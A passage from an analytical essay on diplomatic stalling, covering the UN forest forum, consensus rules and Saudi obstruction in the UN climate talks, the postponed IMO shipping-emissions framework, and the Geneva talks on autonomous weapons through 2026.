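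Some governments still wanted more than a declaration. A European Union draft from about 2006, which the UN has posted as *International Instrument on All Types of Forests* (2014), would have invited states to "subscribe" to an instrument and called a high-level conference to bring it into operation. Subscribing would have shown which governments had made the promises, without making the promises binding. In February 2006 the forum asked its next session to adopt a non-legally binding instrument. That session adopted one in April 2007, fifteen years after the earlier voluntary commitment in Rio.

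Part of the delay reflected real doubt about whether a treaty would help. Some of the experts in 2004 thought a binding instrument would not necessarily improve forest management. The obstacles they listed included poverty, lack of money, poor monitoring and the number of proposals already agreed. A treaty without new funding would not have removed most of these. But this doubt doesn't explain the timetable very well. The forum took two years to settle the terms of reference for a group that met for four days and could only list options. A government that sincerely doubted the value of a treaty would have had reason to get the experts' advice sooner.

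### Hiding failure and acting as a decoy

Dimitrov thinks an empty institution has two political functions. The first is to hide failure. Ministers who have negotiated for years would rather announce a new organisation than admit they have nothing, and most of the public will not read its mandate.

The press coverage in 2000 gives this some support. Bagher Asadi of Iran, one of the co-chairs, said the final session had made significant progress, according to Financial Express' *UN forum on forests on the anvil* (2000). Down To Earth's *United Nations* (2000) reported that governments had agreed to set up a permanent UN body "to protect forests". It also said they had stopped short of the full talks Canada wanted, so anyone who read on could see the failure.

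The second function is to act as a decoy. A government that is asked to do more can point to the existing forest body. In the podcast, Dimitrov paraphrases the states' excuse as "We don't need anything else". This is the more serious charge, because the institution would then be preventing a treaty as well as standing in for one. The effect is close to what Iklé meant by holding off action by others, but here it comes from an institution with a secretariat and an annual meeting.

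A decoy does harm only if the treaty it displaces would have achieved something. Dimitrov points out that most environmental treaties carry no penalties and that states mostly comply with them anyway, which suggests that even a forest treaty without penalties might have changed what governments did. But this compliance is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments tend to sign treaties that ask for little more than they already planned to do. A forest treaty acceptable to the United States and Brazil might have asked for just as little.

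Dimitrov found that governments that wanted a treaty also helped to weaken the forum. They feared that a forum that worked reasonably well would make a treaty look unnecessary, and hoped that one that failed would prove the need for it. These governments were not stalling, since they wanted a binding result, but they helped to weaken the forum just as governments that did not want one did.

Their plan to discredit the forum by weakening it went badly. Such a plan can easily leave a government with a weak institution and nothing else. This one depended on other governments noticing that the forum was failing and concluding that they needed a treaty. When the five years were up, the members instead kept the forum and turned to a voluntary text. In 2015 they agreed to extend the whole arrangement to 2030.

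### The Commission on Sustainable Development

Dimitrov's other cases are the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009 and the UN Commission on Sustainable Development, which governments created in 1992 to follow up the promises made in Rio. The commission could discuss and recommend, but it could not make governments keep those promises. In *The High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development*, Abbott and Bernstein (2015) write that the commission had some early successes but became less and less able to turn discussion into action. Analysts blamed its rigid agenda, its limited capacity to review governments' actions, and its failure to attract finance and economics ministers.

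Governments agreed at a second Rio summit in 2012 to replace the UN Commission on Sustainable Development, and the bargaining over its successor shows how a weak body can emerge without anyone planning it as a decoy. Switzerland proposed a Sustainable Development Council. The United States, Japan, Russia, China and Canada were unenthusiastic about making it autonomous, while Mexico and other developing countries objected to anything outside ECOSOC. Late in the talks, the developing countries' bloc and China proposed a forum in which they would have the numerical advantage. This also suited governments that did not want to pay for a new body or give it much authority. The resulting High-level Political Forum has a very broad mandate and received no substantial new money.

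### Reading intent from a weak mandate

Abbott and Bernstein look at that mismatch between large tasks and small powers, the same kind of evidence Dimitrov relies on, and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think states intended the new forum to practise "orchestration", which means persuading, endorsing and coordinating other organisations so that they do the governing. The treaty on trade in endangered species, for example, relies on a network of environmental groups called TRAFFIC to monitor compliance. A body that works this way doesn't need power over governments, so its weak mandate is not a sign that anyone wanted it to fail.

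They consider it unlikely that governments cynically designed the forum to fail, because it has a high political profile and a likely role in carrying out the UN's development goals. The first reason is not very convincing, since a decoy also needs a high profile. They also admit they have no evidence that the negotiators used the word "orchestration", and they infer the intention largely from the mandate. The weak mandate can't settle the question, because some scholars see in it a plan to govern indirectly and others a plan not to govern at all.

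For the forest talks, Dimitrov does not rely on the text alone; he also has evidence of what happened in the room, which is better evidence. If a weak body is simply the most that states could agree on, somebody should have asked for more and given way only when a government whose support they needed refused. The last night of the February 2000 talks partly fits this, since treaty supporters asked for stronger wording and the United States refused. But the supporters also helped to weaken the forum, so some of its weakness came from governments that would have accepted more. Nobody can tell how strong a forum the United States would have tolerated, because the governments most likely to press for a strong one had a reason not to.

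Dimitrov's earlier explanation also makes bad faith harder to prove. In 2005 Dimitrov argued that an international norm in favour of environmental cooperation kept governments from walking away from failed talks. Min similarly found that outside pressure brings warring states to talks they do not want. A government that feels unable to leave may agree to a harmless forum without planning to use it against a treaty. Both explanations can be true, perhaps of different governments, but only the decoy explanation involves stalling.

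The forum's later record does little to support its defenders. Orchestration depends on information and on the cooperation of governments, but fewer than a quarter of the forum's members submitted the voluntary reviews that were supposed to be a main source for its 2026 report on the global goals. One participant in the May 2026 session called the forum "a talk shop". Because its mandate does not extend to carrying out projects, it cannot receive money from the large environmental funds. Its supporters reply that it is still the only body with universal membership that deals solely with forests of all types, and that it keeps attention on a subject that many governments rank low. This is useful work, but it is much less than the mandate describes.

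The United States does not fully fit the decoy theory either. In past years it was the largest contributor to the forum's trust fund, according to IISD, the research institute that publishes Earth Negotiations Bulletin. A government that wanted the forum only as an excuse could have spent less, although the forum might not have lasted without funding. In May 2026 the American delegation appeared once during the week, to dissociate itself from the election of an Iranian vice-chair.

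## Climate negotiations and the postponed vote on shipping emissions

Dimitrov calls the UN forest forum an empty institution because it had no power to open treaty negotiations. The UN climate talks do have that power. Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992, and under it they have negotiated the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. But they have never agreed on how their annual conference, the COP, should make decisions when a government objects.

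### The missing voting rule

The convention required the first COP, held in Berlin in 1995, to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. The secretariat based its draft on the rules of earlier environmental treaties. Under draft Rule 42, a two-thirds majority could decide if every effort at consensus failed. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, calls this provision unremarkable for a UN body.

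Before the Berlin conference, members of the oil producers' cartel OPEC, chiefly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, began to argue that it should take substantive decisions only by consensus. American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies were advising them. During meetings, they passed notes to the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates, and sometimes whispered in their ears, to prompt further objections. The chair of the preparatory talks, Raúl Estrada Oyuela, eventually barred anyone without a government badge from the floor.

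The oil exporters had good reason to fight over procedure then, because Saudi Arabia could block any protocol alone if adoption required consensus. The Berlin conference had to review whether rich countries' commitments were adequate, and Germany and an alliance of small island states had already submitted draft protocols with binding emission targets.

A second dispute, over financial decisions, helped them. Developing countries wanted to vote on these decisions, while donors, especially the United States and France, insisted on consensus. Negotiators were moving towards a double majority, which would require the support of most donors and most recipients, but the United States and some European countries refused it. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters majority for all decisions, including financial ones. Developing countries liked the idea, but donors could never have accepted a rule under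 which recipients would always outvote them.

OPEC's proposal looks much like one of Nogee's jokers. Its members had argued that votes on substance were unacceptable, so they probably did not want votes on every subject. An opinion piece in Climate Home News, *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules*, calls the blocking of Rule 42 an "act of sabotage". That fairly describes the oil exporters' part, but the donors also preferred a veto where their own money was at stake, and their refusal gave OPEC cover.

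A note by the UNFCCC (1997) secretariat records that the Berlin conference decided to apply the draft rules without Rule 42. Every COP since has done the same. The arrangement is hard to undo because adopting the rules takes consensus, so any government that opposes voting can block their adoption and so keep its veto. Adoption of the rules is now the oldest unresolved item on the COP's agenda.

The convention allows three-quarters of its parties to amend it, and in 2011 Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed using that power to add a voting rule. Their amendment would have let 75 per cent of those voting take a decision as a last resort, according to Khaleej Times' *Mexicans try to break climate talk deadlock*. But each government would have had to ratify the change, so the rule might have bound some parties and not others. The proposal never gained enough support, and governments have not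 discussed it since 2018. A few oil exporters could not have defeated it alone, so many other governments must also have been content with consensus, or at least unwilling to fight for an alternative.

### Saudi Arabia's tactics

In an earlier article, *Striving for No* (2008), Depledge examined the Saudi delegation. She objected to the common assumption that everyone at a negotiation wants an agreement, and described delegations that take part to prevent one. This is close to the definition of stalling used here. The tactics at issue are disputing the agenda, linking unrelated items, raising procedural objections and demanding compensation for lost oil income.

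**Agenda disputes** can delay talks because delegates normally have to adopt an agenda before they can negotiate anything on it, and adopting it takes consensus too. Shortly before Berlin, OPEC demanded that the rules reserve a seat for fossil fuel exporters on the bureau, the committee that helps run the conference. Small island states already had one because climate change threatens them directly. Negotiators settled the matter with an informal understanding, but the dispute took up time in the last session before the conference. In 2013, Russia's demand for a new agenda item on decision-making paralysed one of the convention's permanent bodies for a whole session.

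The convention provides a basis for linking agenda items. One of its paragraphs asks governments to consider both developing countries harmed by climate change and those harmed by other countries' measures against it, including countries that depend on oil exports. Saudi negotiators have long insisted that the two subjects advance together. This lets them hold up help for a country facing floods until there is progress for oil exporters. The link puts pressure only on the flooded country, because it needs help soon and the oil exporter can wait.

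The demand for compensation rests on the same paragraph. It has some logic, since a country that earns most of its export income from oil would lose a great deal if the world stopped burning it. But rich countries were never likely to pay Saudi Arabia for unsold oil. They missed their own target of $100 billion a year for poorer countries in 2020 and 2021, as De Pryck, Viola and colleagues (2025) note in *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. A delegation can revive such a demand whenever other talks are going well.

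Procedural objections use up time, which burdens some countries more than others. De Pryck and colleagues point out that poor countries often send small delegations, which struggle to cover parallel meetings and to keep going when talks run into the night. A large delegation that raises one objection after another can therefore wear down the governments that most want a result.

De Pryck and colleagues distinguish procedural obstruction, which slows the talks, from substantive obstruction, such as keeping a subject off the agenda or making a text vague. They also cite other scholars' framework, which counts preferring further discussion to decisions as a tactic.

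All this could still be the open defence of an economic interest, since Saudi Arabia sells oil and every government at the talks protects some industry. Objections that do more to prevent a decision than to protect that interest are better evidence of deliberate obstruction. OPEC's switch from consensus to voting on everything is one example. In another, in June 2010, Saudi Arabia blocked a request from small island states for the secretariat to prepare a technical paper on how to limit warming to 1.5°C. The paper would not have obliged anyone to burn less oil. It might have strengthened the case for doing so, which gives Saudi Arabia a motive, but a government looking for terms it could accept would usually want to know the options.

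CSSN's *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023), from a research network that studies opposition to climate policy, reports that Saudi envoys are among the most active in every track of the talks and contest new climate science as a core strategy. Depledge had considered in 2008 whether Saudi Arabia might be moving beyond obstruction, but CSSN saw little sign of this fifteen years later.

Saudi Arabia has nevertheless joined the treaties it resisted. It ratified the Kyoto Protocol in January 2005, two weeks before the protocol took effect and after Russia's ratification had made that certain, and it later joined the Paris Agreement. It therefore looks more like the reluctant staller than the determined one, since it joined when it could no longer prolong the talks without a result. It also gave up little by joining Kyoto, because the protocol set no targets for developing countries,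 and membership gave it a say in how the protocol developed.

De Pryck and colleagues judge that most major emitters, not just Saudi Arabia, have taken positions that could count as obstructive. The Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, gives "Fossil of the Day" awards to governments that it accuses of holding up the talks. Recipients at the 2023 conference included Saudi Arabia, the European Union, Norway and Brazil. The awards are a poor measure of who obstructs most, because the network tends to pick governments that it thinks it can embarrass.

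### Copenhagen and Cancún

The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 was supposed to settle what would follow Kyoto's first round of targets. The mandate governments had agreed in Bali two years earlier did not require a treaty, though many people expected one. It required only that they "reach an agreed outcome and adopt a decision".

As the conference approached, delegations could see that no treaty would be ready. According to Dimitrov, they planned a "comprehensive decision" to hide this failure. A COP decision generally has no legal force of its own and needs no ratification, but ministers could have presented a long one, touching on every subject under negotiation, as the result they had promised.

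Governments had an honest reason for not agreeing on a treaty. The United States Senate had not passed a climate law, so American negotiators could not confidently promise binding cuts, and other large emitters would not act without the United States. It is also sensible to prepare a lesser outcome when the main one is out of reach. But the plan shows that governments knew before the conference opened that they would not deliver what the public expected.

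At the end of the Copenhagen climate conference, a small group of leaders wrote a short text, the Copenhagen Accord. Six countries opposed it in the final plenary, so the conference, which decides by consensus, could only take note of the accord, not adopt it. One of the six was Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state that thought the accord far too weak. A veto under the consensus rule is poor evidence of stalling, because governments that want much stronger rules use it too.

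A year later in Cancún, Bolivia was alone in opposing the two main texts. According to Third World Resurgence, the texts would have brought much of the Copenhagen Accord into the formal process, and Bolivia objected to them at one meeting after another until the last plenary. Its ambassador, Pablo Solón, said that consensus meant nobody had explicitly objected, and that Bolivia was objecting. The conference president, the Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity and that one country could not veto what 193 others wanted. She brought down the gavel and declared the texts adopted. Solón warned, "It may be Bolivia tonight, but it could be any country tomorrow", according to a report reprinted in Ecolomics International's *Cancun 2010 Analyses*.

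Depledge recounts that two years later, at Doha, the Qatari president of the conference gavelled through an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol while ignoring an unmistakable Russian request to speak. The override secured the amendment, but Russia's grievance over it led to the agenda dispute of 2013, and negotiators lost a session that year.

A bold chair can sometimes override a veto, but other governments can't rely on that. Nobody has defined how many objections it takes to break a consensus, or whether it matters who makes them. A chair who would overrule Bolivia might well hesitate to overrule a more powerful country such as China. In 2018 Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming, and the text failed. In 2021 China, India and South Africa led objections to a promise to phase out coal, and the conference changed it to "phase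 down".

Defenders of consensus can point out that governments adopted both Kyoto and Paris without a voting rule. An outvoted country can also decline to ratify, so a vote might only have delayed its refusal. Depledge accepts that consensus did not prevent the main agreements, but reports a common view that it made progress slower and more incremental. She adds that governments have abandoned, weakened or deferred countless smaller decisions because of a handful of objections.

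### Belém and Antalya

At COP30, held in Belém in November 2025, the Brazilian hosts promoted a "roadmap" for moving away from fossil fuels. The roadmap would have been voluntary, but governments could not agree to mention it in the final decision. ADHRB's *Saudi Arabia's Role in Obstructing the Energy Transition at COP30* (2026) accuses a Saudi-led coalition of blocking provisions through the consensus rule, delaying discussions and holding closed meetings. ADHRB campaigns on human rights in the Gulf states, so it is not neutral, but the tactics it lists are familiar.

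The roles were partly reversed a year later at COP31 in Antalya. The Turkish and Australian conference leaders proposed an "Antalya pact" that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The European Union, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The conference president, Murat Kurum, did not try to overrule the objections as Espinosa had in Cancún. "I understand that there is no agreement," he told the closing plenary, according to Fletcher's *COP31 Climate Summit That Could Not Say ‘Fossil Fuels’* (2026).

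Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for the pact's collapse. They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned the move away from fossil fuels, a demand not supported by groups that together represent more than 100 developing countries. Many of those countries said they would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. The article relies heavily on unnamed sources, and its publisher, the Third World Network, generally takes the developing countries' side.

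The European Union's conduct fits hard bargaining better than stalling, because it asked for stronger language and said openly what it would refuse. An outsider could still mistake it for a joker if the Union knew that its demand could not succeed, and it had reason to know, since the same idea had failed in Belém. The oil exporters could support a text that required little of them and look like the reasonable party.

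Governments do apply draft Rule 16, which automatically moves any item they have not completed to the agenda of the next session. This fallback suits any government that wants to stall, because there is no penalty for missing the deadline. In Antalya, governments used it for their work programme on cutting emissions, guidance on national climate plans, and the item on how the climate talks should take decisions.

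Carrying an item over is sometimes harmless. Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* explains that governments had invoked Rule 16 earlier in 2026 for a text on adapting to climate change. They then adopted a decision on that subject in Antalya.

### The shipping framework

Governments can vote at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. Ships produce about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and in 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of net zero by around 2050. To reach it, they drafted the Net-Zero Framework, which would be binding on ships.

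The framework would limit the greenhouse gases a ship emits per unit of energy it uses, and tighten the limit over time. It has two tiers of targets, one stricter than the other, and a ship that missed them would have to buy "remedial units" at a price that depends on the tier. The money would go into a fund that helps developing countries clean up their shipping. The small island states had asked for a flat levy on all emissions, so the framework was already a compromise for them.

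Members approved the draft in April 2025 and met again in October to adopt it. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the October session for a year, and the motion passed.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: approve the draft framework | 63 | 16 | 24 |
| October 2025: adjourn adoption for a year | 57 | 49 | 21 |

Only 16 states had voted against the framework in April, so at least 41 of the 57 that voted for delay six months later had supported it, abstained or not taken part in the April vote.

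American pressure is the obvious explanation for part of this change. The United States had left the April talks. A week before the October vote, its secretaries of state, energy and transportation threatened port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials if governments supported the framework. President Trump called the framework a "Global Green New Scam Tax" on shipping. Diplomats also complained to reporters about pressure on individual delegates. Nobody outside the governments concerned can say how many votes this pressure changed.

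Supporters of the delay gave other reasons, saying that members needed more time to reach consensus, that the charges would raise the price of traded goods, and that the IMO had not yet written the detailed guidelines. Some of these worries were probably sincere, especially in poor countries that import most of their food by sea. But the text members had approved in April already included the charges, and a year's delay would not lower them.

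Adopting the framework requires two-thirds of the parties voting, while adjourning requires a simple majority. Even if all 49 states that voted against delay had then voted for adoption, 25 votes against would have defeated it. The comparison is rough, because only parties to the relevant treaty annex may vote on adoption, but it suggests that the framework was at risk even without the Saudi motion.

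Because governments could vote on the framework, neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States could block it just by objecting, as either could have done at a COP. They needed other governments to vote with them, with just over a third of votes required to defeat adoption or a majority to postpone it. The additional votes needed for postponement were probably easier to win, because a government that feared American penalties but did not want to vote against climate policy could support a delay without taking a position on the framework. The United States openly wanted to end the framework, and the motion to postpone helped it by giving less committed governments a milder option than rejection.

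A vote at least shows how many governments were on each side. When a climate text is dropped because of objections in a late-night consultation, the public may never learn how many governments wanted it.

### When the year ended

The postponed session was due to resume on 4 December 2026, at the end of a week-long meeting of the IMO's environment committee. In September the framework seemed to be holding. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that it had come through a preparatory round largely intact, despite opponents' attempts to weaken it there.

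The last preparatory group met in late November and ended without a common text. Japan and Singapore had led informal talks and summarised them, but the group did not adopt the summary because some members objected to recognising it formally. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) cites researchers at University College London who found that most of the states that spoke still backed the main design. Several delegations also argued that mandatory payments of any kind fell outside the treaty annex that the framework would amend. If they were right, redrafting could not save the fund. They raised this basic objection late, nineteen months after members had approved the draft.

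The session to adopt the framework did not resume. It could do so only if the environment committee confirmed it, and on the first morning of the committee's meeting, the IMO extended that meeting into the Friday set aside for the vote, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). Opponents had needed a majority to postpone the decision in 2025, but this time the change to the timetable postponed it without a vote.

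Members instead approved an outline for a replacement. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline merges the two sets of targets into one, which would split in two at an unspecified later date, and gives no figures for the targets. Companies could also comply by investing in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into the fund. They could earn a return on those investments, so a shipowner might profit from missing a target. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this option, and one delegate said that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work".

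The new rules would take effect in 2029 instead of 2027, and ships would have to start complying in 2030. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said negotiators would work on the new text in April 2027 and would not reconsider the framework approved in 2025. The motion was only to allow more time, but its result, at least for now, is a different and weaker proposal.

Dominguez gave a respectable reason for not holding a vote. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that he said members were looking for a compromise, and that forcing a decision could make it harder to write the guidelines and set up the checks that any system would need. The IMO's rules support him to some extent. Even after adoption, an amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of the world's tonnage.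 A few countries register a very large share of the world's ships, so their objections could have blocked an amendment that had passed narrowly.

The framework's supporters may also have avoided a vote they expected to lose. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries backed the core design and that "a handful of countries thwarted progress". But in a body that votes, a handful of opponents can't fully explain the delay. Because no vote was held, outsiders can't tell whether the supporters lacked the necessary two-thirds majority or had it and preferred not to use it.

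Industry does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said it was disappointed by the lack of a deal and asked for a single set of global rules to replace regional carbon charges, according to Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Its secretary-general also saw "real progress" and renewed cooperation between governments. He asked for a "fit for purpose" framework, though, which may not mean the one that members approved in 2025.

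Tonga attached a statement to the draft outline, warning that the outline was "simply delaying the major fights" until the next session, where delegates might be unable to resolve their differences and put off agreement again. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, said island nations were willing to press their case elsewhere, for example at the International Court of Justice.

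## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, a single government can stop a decision by objecting to it, whereas opponents of the shipping framework had to win other governments' votes to delay it.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. It has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Most of its rules are in five protocols, each covering a kind of weapon or its remains, and supporters of new law on autonomous weapons want a sixth. The 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before armies were widely using them. The latest, from 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war, so the convention has not restricted a new kind of weapon for about 30 years.

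By long practice, the parties decide by consensus, and military powers presumably find the convention easier to accept because nobody can outvote them there.

### From informal meetings to a draft text

In 2013 the parties agreed that experts should meet informally to talk about new technology for autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Their discussions could not lead directly to a rule, but they were a reasonable way to begin, since governments had not yet agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. At the 2016 Review Conference, a larger meeting held about every five years, the parties replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. The group is open to every party, and despite its name, many of its speakers are diplomats.

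In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles that the group had drafted, but these created no new obligations. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for using such weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

Treaty supporters first seriously tried to get a negotiating mandate at the Review Conference of December 2021. They failed because several states opposed it, including the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel, as Kahn (2021) reported in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*. The parties instead told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations 2022). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called this mandate ambiguous and said it fell "shockingly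 short" of what was needed after eight years of discussion.

In 2023 the group received a more specific mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could work on the same draft. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round. The group had 30 days of formal meetings in three years, along with many informal consultations.

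By the end of 2025 the GGE on LAWS had a fairly detailed draft. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It would prohibit the use of such weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It says only that states "should" restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out alone. According to an introductory note, nothing was agreed until everything was.

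Support for turning the draft into law grew quickly. In September 2025 a group of 42 states called for negotiations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The peace organisation WILPF reported that the number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. By September it was 76, including 70 of the parties to the convention, or 55 per cent, which would be enough if the convention made decisions by simple majority.

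### The expert group's last session

The group's last session opened on 31 August 2026. The chair reminded delegates that they had to agree on a set of elements, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). By 4 September a majority supported the draft, but diplomats told Reuters that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) also reported that Washington had formally asked at least six governments for their support on the text. One diplomat took this to mean that the Americans wanted an agreement, but another said their position had hardened over the previous six months.

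On 26 September, the Washington Post published the fullest account of the final day, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to NV's summary, *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), American and Russian diplomats "hammered away at the document" for about 15 hours. Each government had around ten lawyers there, nearly twice the diplomatic presence of other delegations, and the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to follow. The cameras were off, and civil society observers had been asked to leave, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

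Human Rights Watch (2026) says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changing widely supported provisions. The table compares the December draft with accounts of the report the group adopted.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" in the chain of command | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account from the design stage | Removed |
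| Legal scope | International law, "in particular" humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Absent, according to France |
| Review of modified weapons | Review any change that significantly affects targeting | Absent, according to France |

The Post's sources also said the two delegations removed a requirement for people to check targets identified by AI before a strike. The December draft calls for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, but it has no rule in quite the words the sources used.

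The Post reported that the Americans and Russians deleted the words "predictable" and "reliable", and Human Rights Watch also lists both ideas among the removals, along with explainability and traceability. But both words were already missing from the December draft. At a consultation in January 2026, some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was gone, according to Reaching Critical Will. If the Post's sources are right, delegates must have put the words back during the year, before they were deleted again in September.

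The adopted report still describes human control and judgement as necessary for complying with the law, so the text doesn't fully support the warning by Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch that the changes "could mean machines can make life‑and‑death decisions without human control". The changes did remove much of the detail about what such control involves, which leaves each army more freedom to decide for itself. Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

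This late bargaining does not prove stalling. The report was non-binding, but later negotiators might have built a treaty on it, so a government with strong views on the content had good reason to fight over the wording. The chair thought every delegation had made difficult concessions. But the group's mandate was about to expire, so if the other delegations had rejected the deletions, they would have had no agreed text to take to the Review Conference in November.

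### The argument over existing law

On 8 September, a few days after the group finished, governments explained their positions at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference. An automatic transcript appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

Russia said international law already applied fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce the harm done in war. It considered human control important, but said each state should choose its own form. Russia wanted a new mandate under which the expert group would "remain a forum for discussions".

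The American delegate was less direct about a treaty. The delegate praised the September report and said the group needed more time on questions such as how existing law applies to these weapons and when states should review a modified system. This would almost certainly take several years, the delegate said, with more sessions each year and subgroups for technical subjects. Washington had by then made clear elsewhere that it favoured something closer to guidelines, because humanitarian law already governed the conduct of war. India and Turkey supported that view.

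This argument has some force. A commander who launches a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians already breaks the law, whatever technology it uses. Several of the prohibitions in the December draft restate that law with the words "autonomous weapon" added. A treaty written now might also describe the technology badly, or discourage weapons that would kill fewer civilians than the ones they replace.

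The majority replied that governments had not written the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Those laws require attackers to take precautions and weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but they do not specify how long a machine may search for targets or how many it may attack before a person checks again. Austria warned that without common rules each country would develop its own interpretation. The argument that general law is enough would also have counted against the protocol banning blinding lasers, since the general prohibition on unnecessary suffering was much older.

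Some governments were more concerned with which states would take part. South Korea wanted all major states involved so that any rules would be practical and effective. India said that discussions should not produce parallel rules elsewhere. A government could make either argument and still support a treaty. South Africa, for example, asked for a clear negotiating mandate and also warned against moving the subject to another body.

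The request for more time is harder to judge. France, which said it could accept a negotiating mandate, agreed that experts still had work to do on three difficult problems: reviewing modified weapons, limiting a weapon's power to change its own mission, and testing. But the December draft already had a provision on reviewing modified weapons, on which the group had provisionally reached consensus. Nine months later the United States named this subject as one the group had lacked time to agree on. The public record doesn't show which delegation had the provision removed, so it can't establish that the United States created the gap it cited. Austria complained more generally that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and concluded that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle anything.

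Panama said that if the group was only going to repeat the discussions of the past ten years, it should meet for no more than five days a year, down from ten under the previous mandate.

### Russia and the agenda

On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Under the Irish-led plan, experts would meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting, according to the summary of a Guardian article in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The 25 days would be nearly as many as the expert group had met in three years.

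The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, with the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presiding. Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda at the first session in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observers include campaign groups, the Red Cross and states that have not joined the convention.

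Russia had used the same objection before. In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules of procedure without restrictions on observers, so the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting had a shortened format with no general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. The parties used it to set the dates for 2026.

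In a paper that the United Nations (2025) published in November 2025, Russia proposed that each non-governmental body speak only once, informally, after states had discussed every substantive item. Russia said this would save time. Treaties are made between governments, and a state may sincerely think that campaigners take up too much of a short meeting. Russia had also raised this objection at meetings where no treaty mandate was at stake, so it did not invent it for the 2026 agenda dispute.

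Still, it was a poor way to save time at a five-day conference. Delegates did much of the later bargaining in private, so the public could not hear who asked for each change. On the final day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair because several non-member states had been shut out of the negotiations.

By the middle of the week, 98 states supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, as described by the legal news service Jurist. The earlier figure of 76 measured support for moving to negotiations, so part of the increase may come from including governments that were only open to them. Some governments' positions are also unclear. The Guardian named France and Germany among states that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, although both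 had joined the October call for a negotiating mandate. They may have backed the mandate while expecting or hoping for a weaker agreement.

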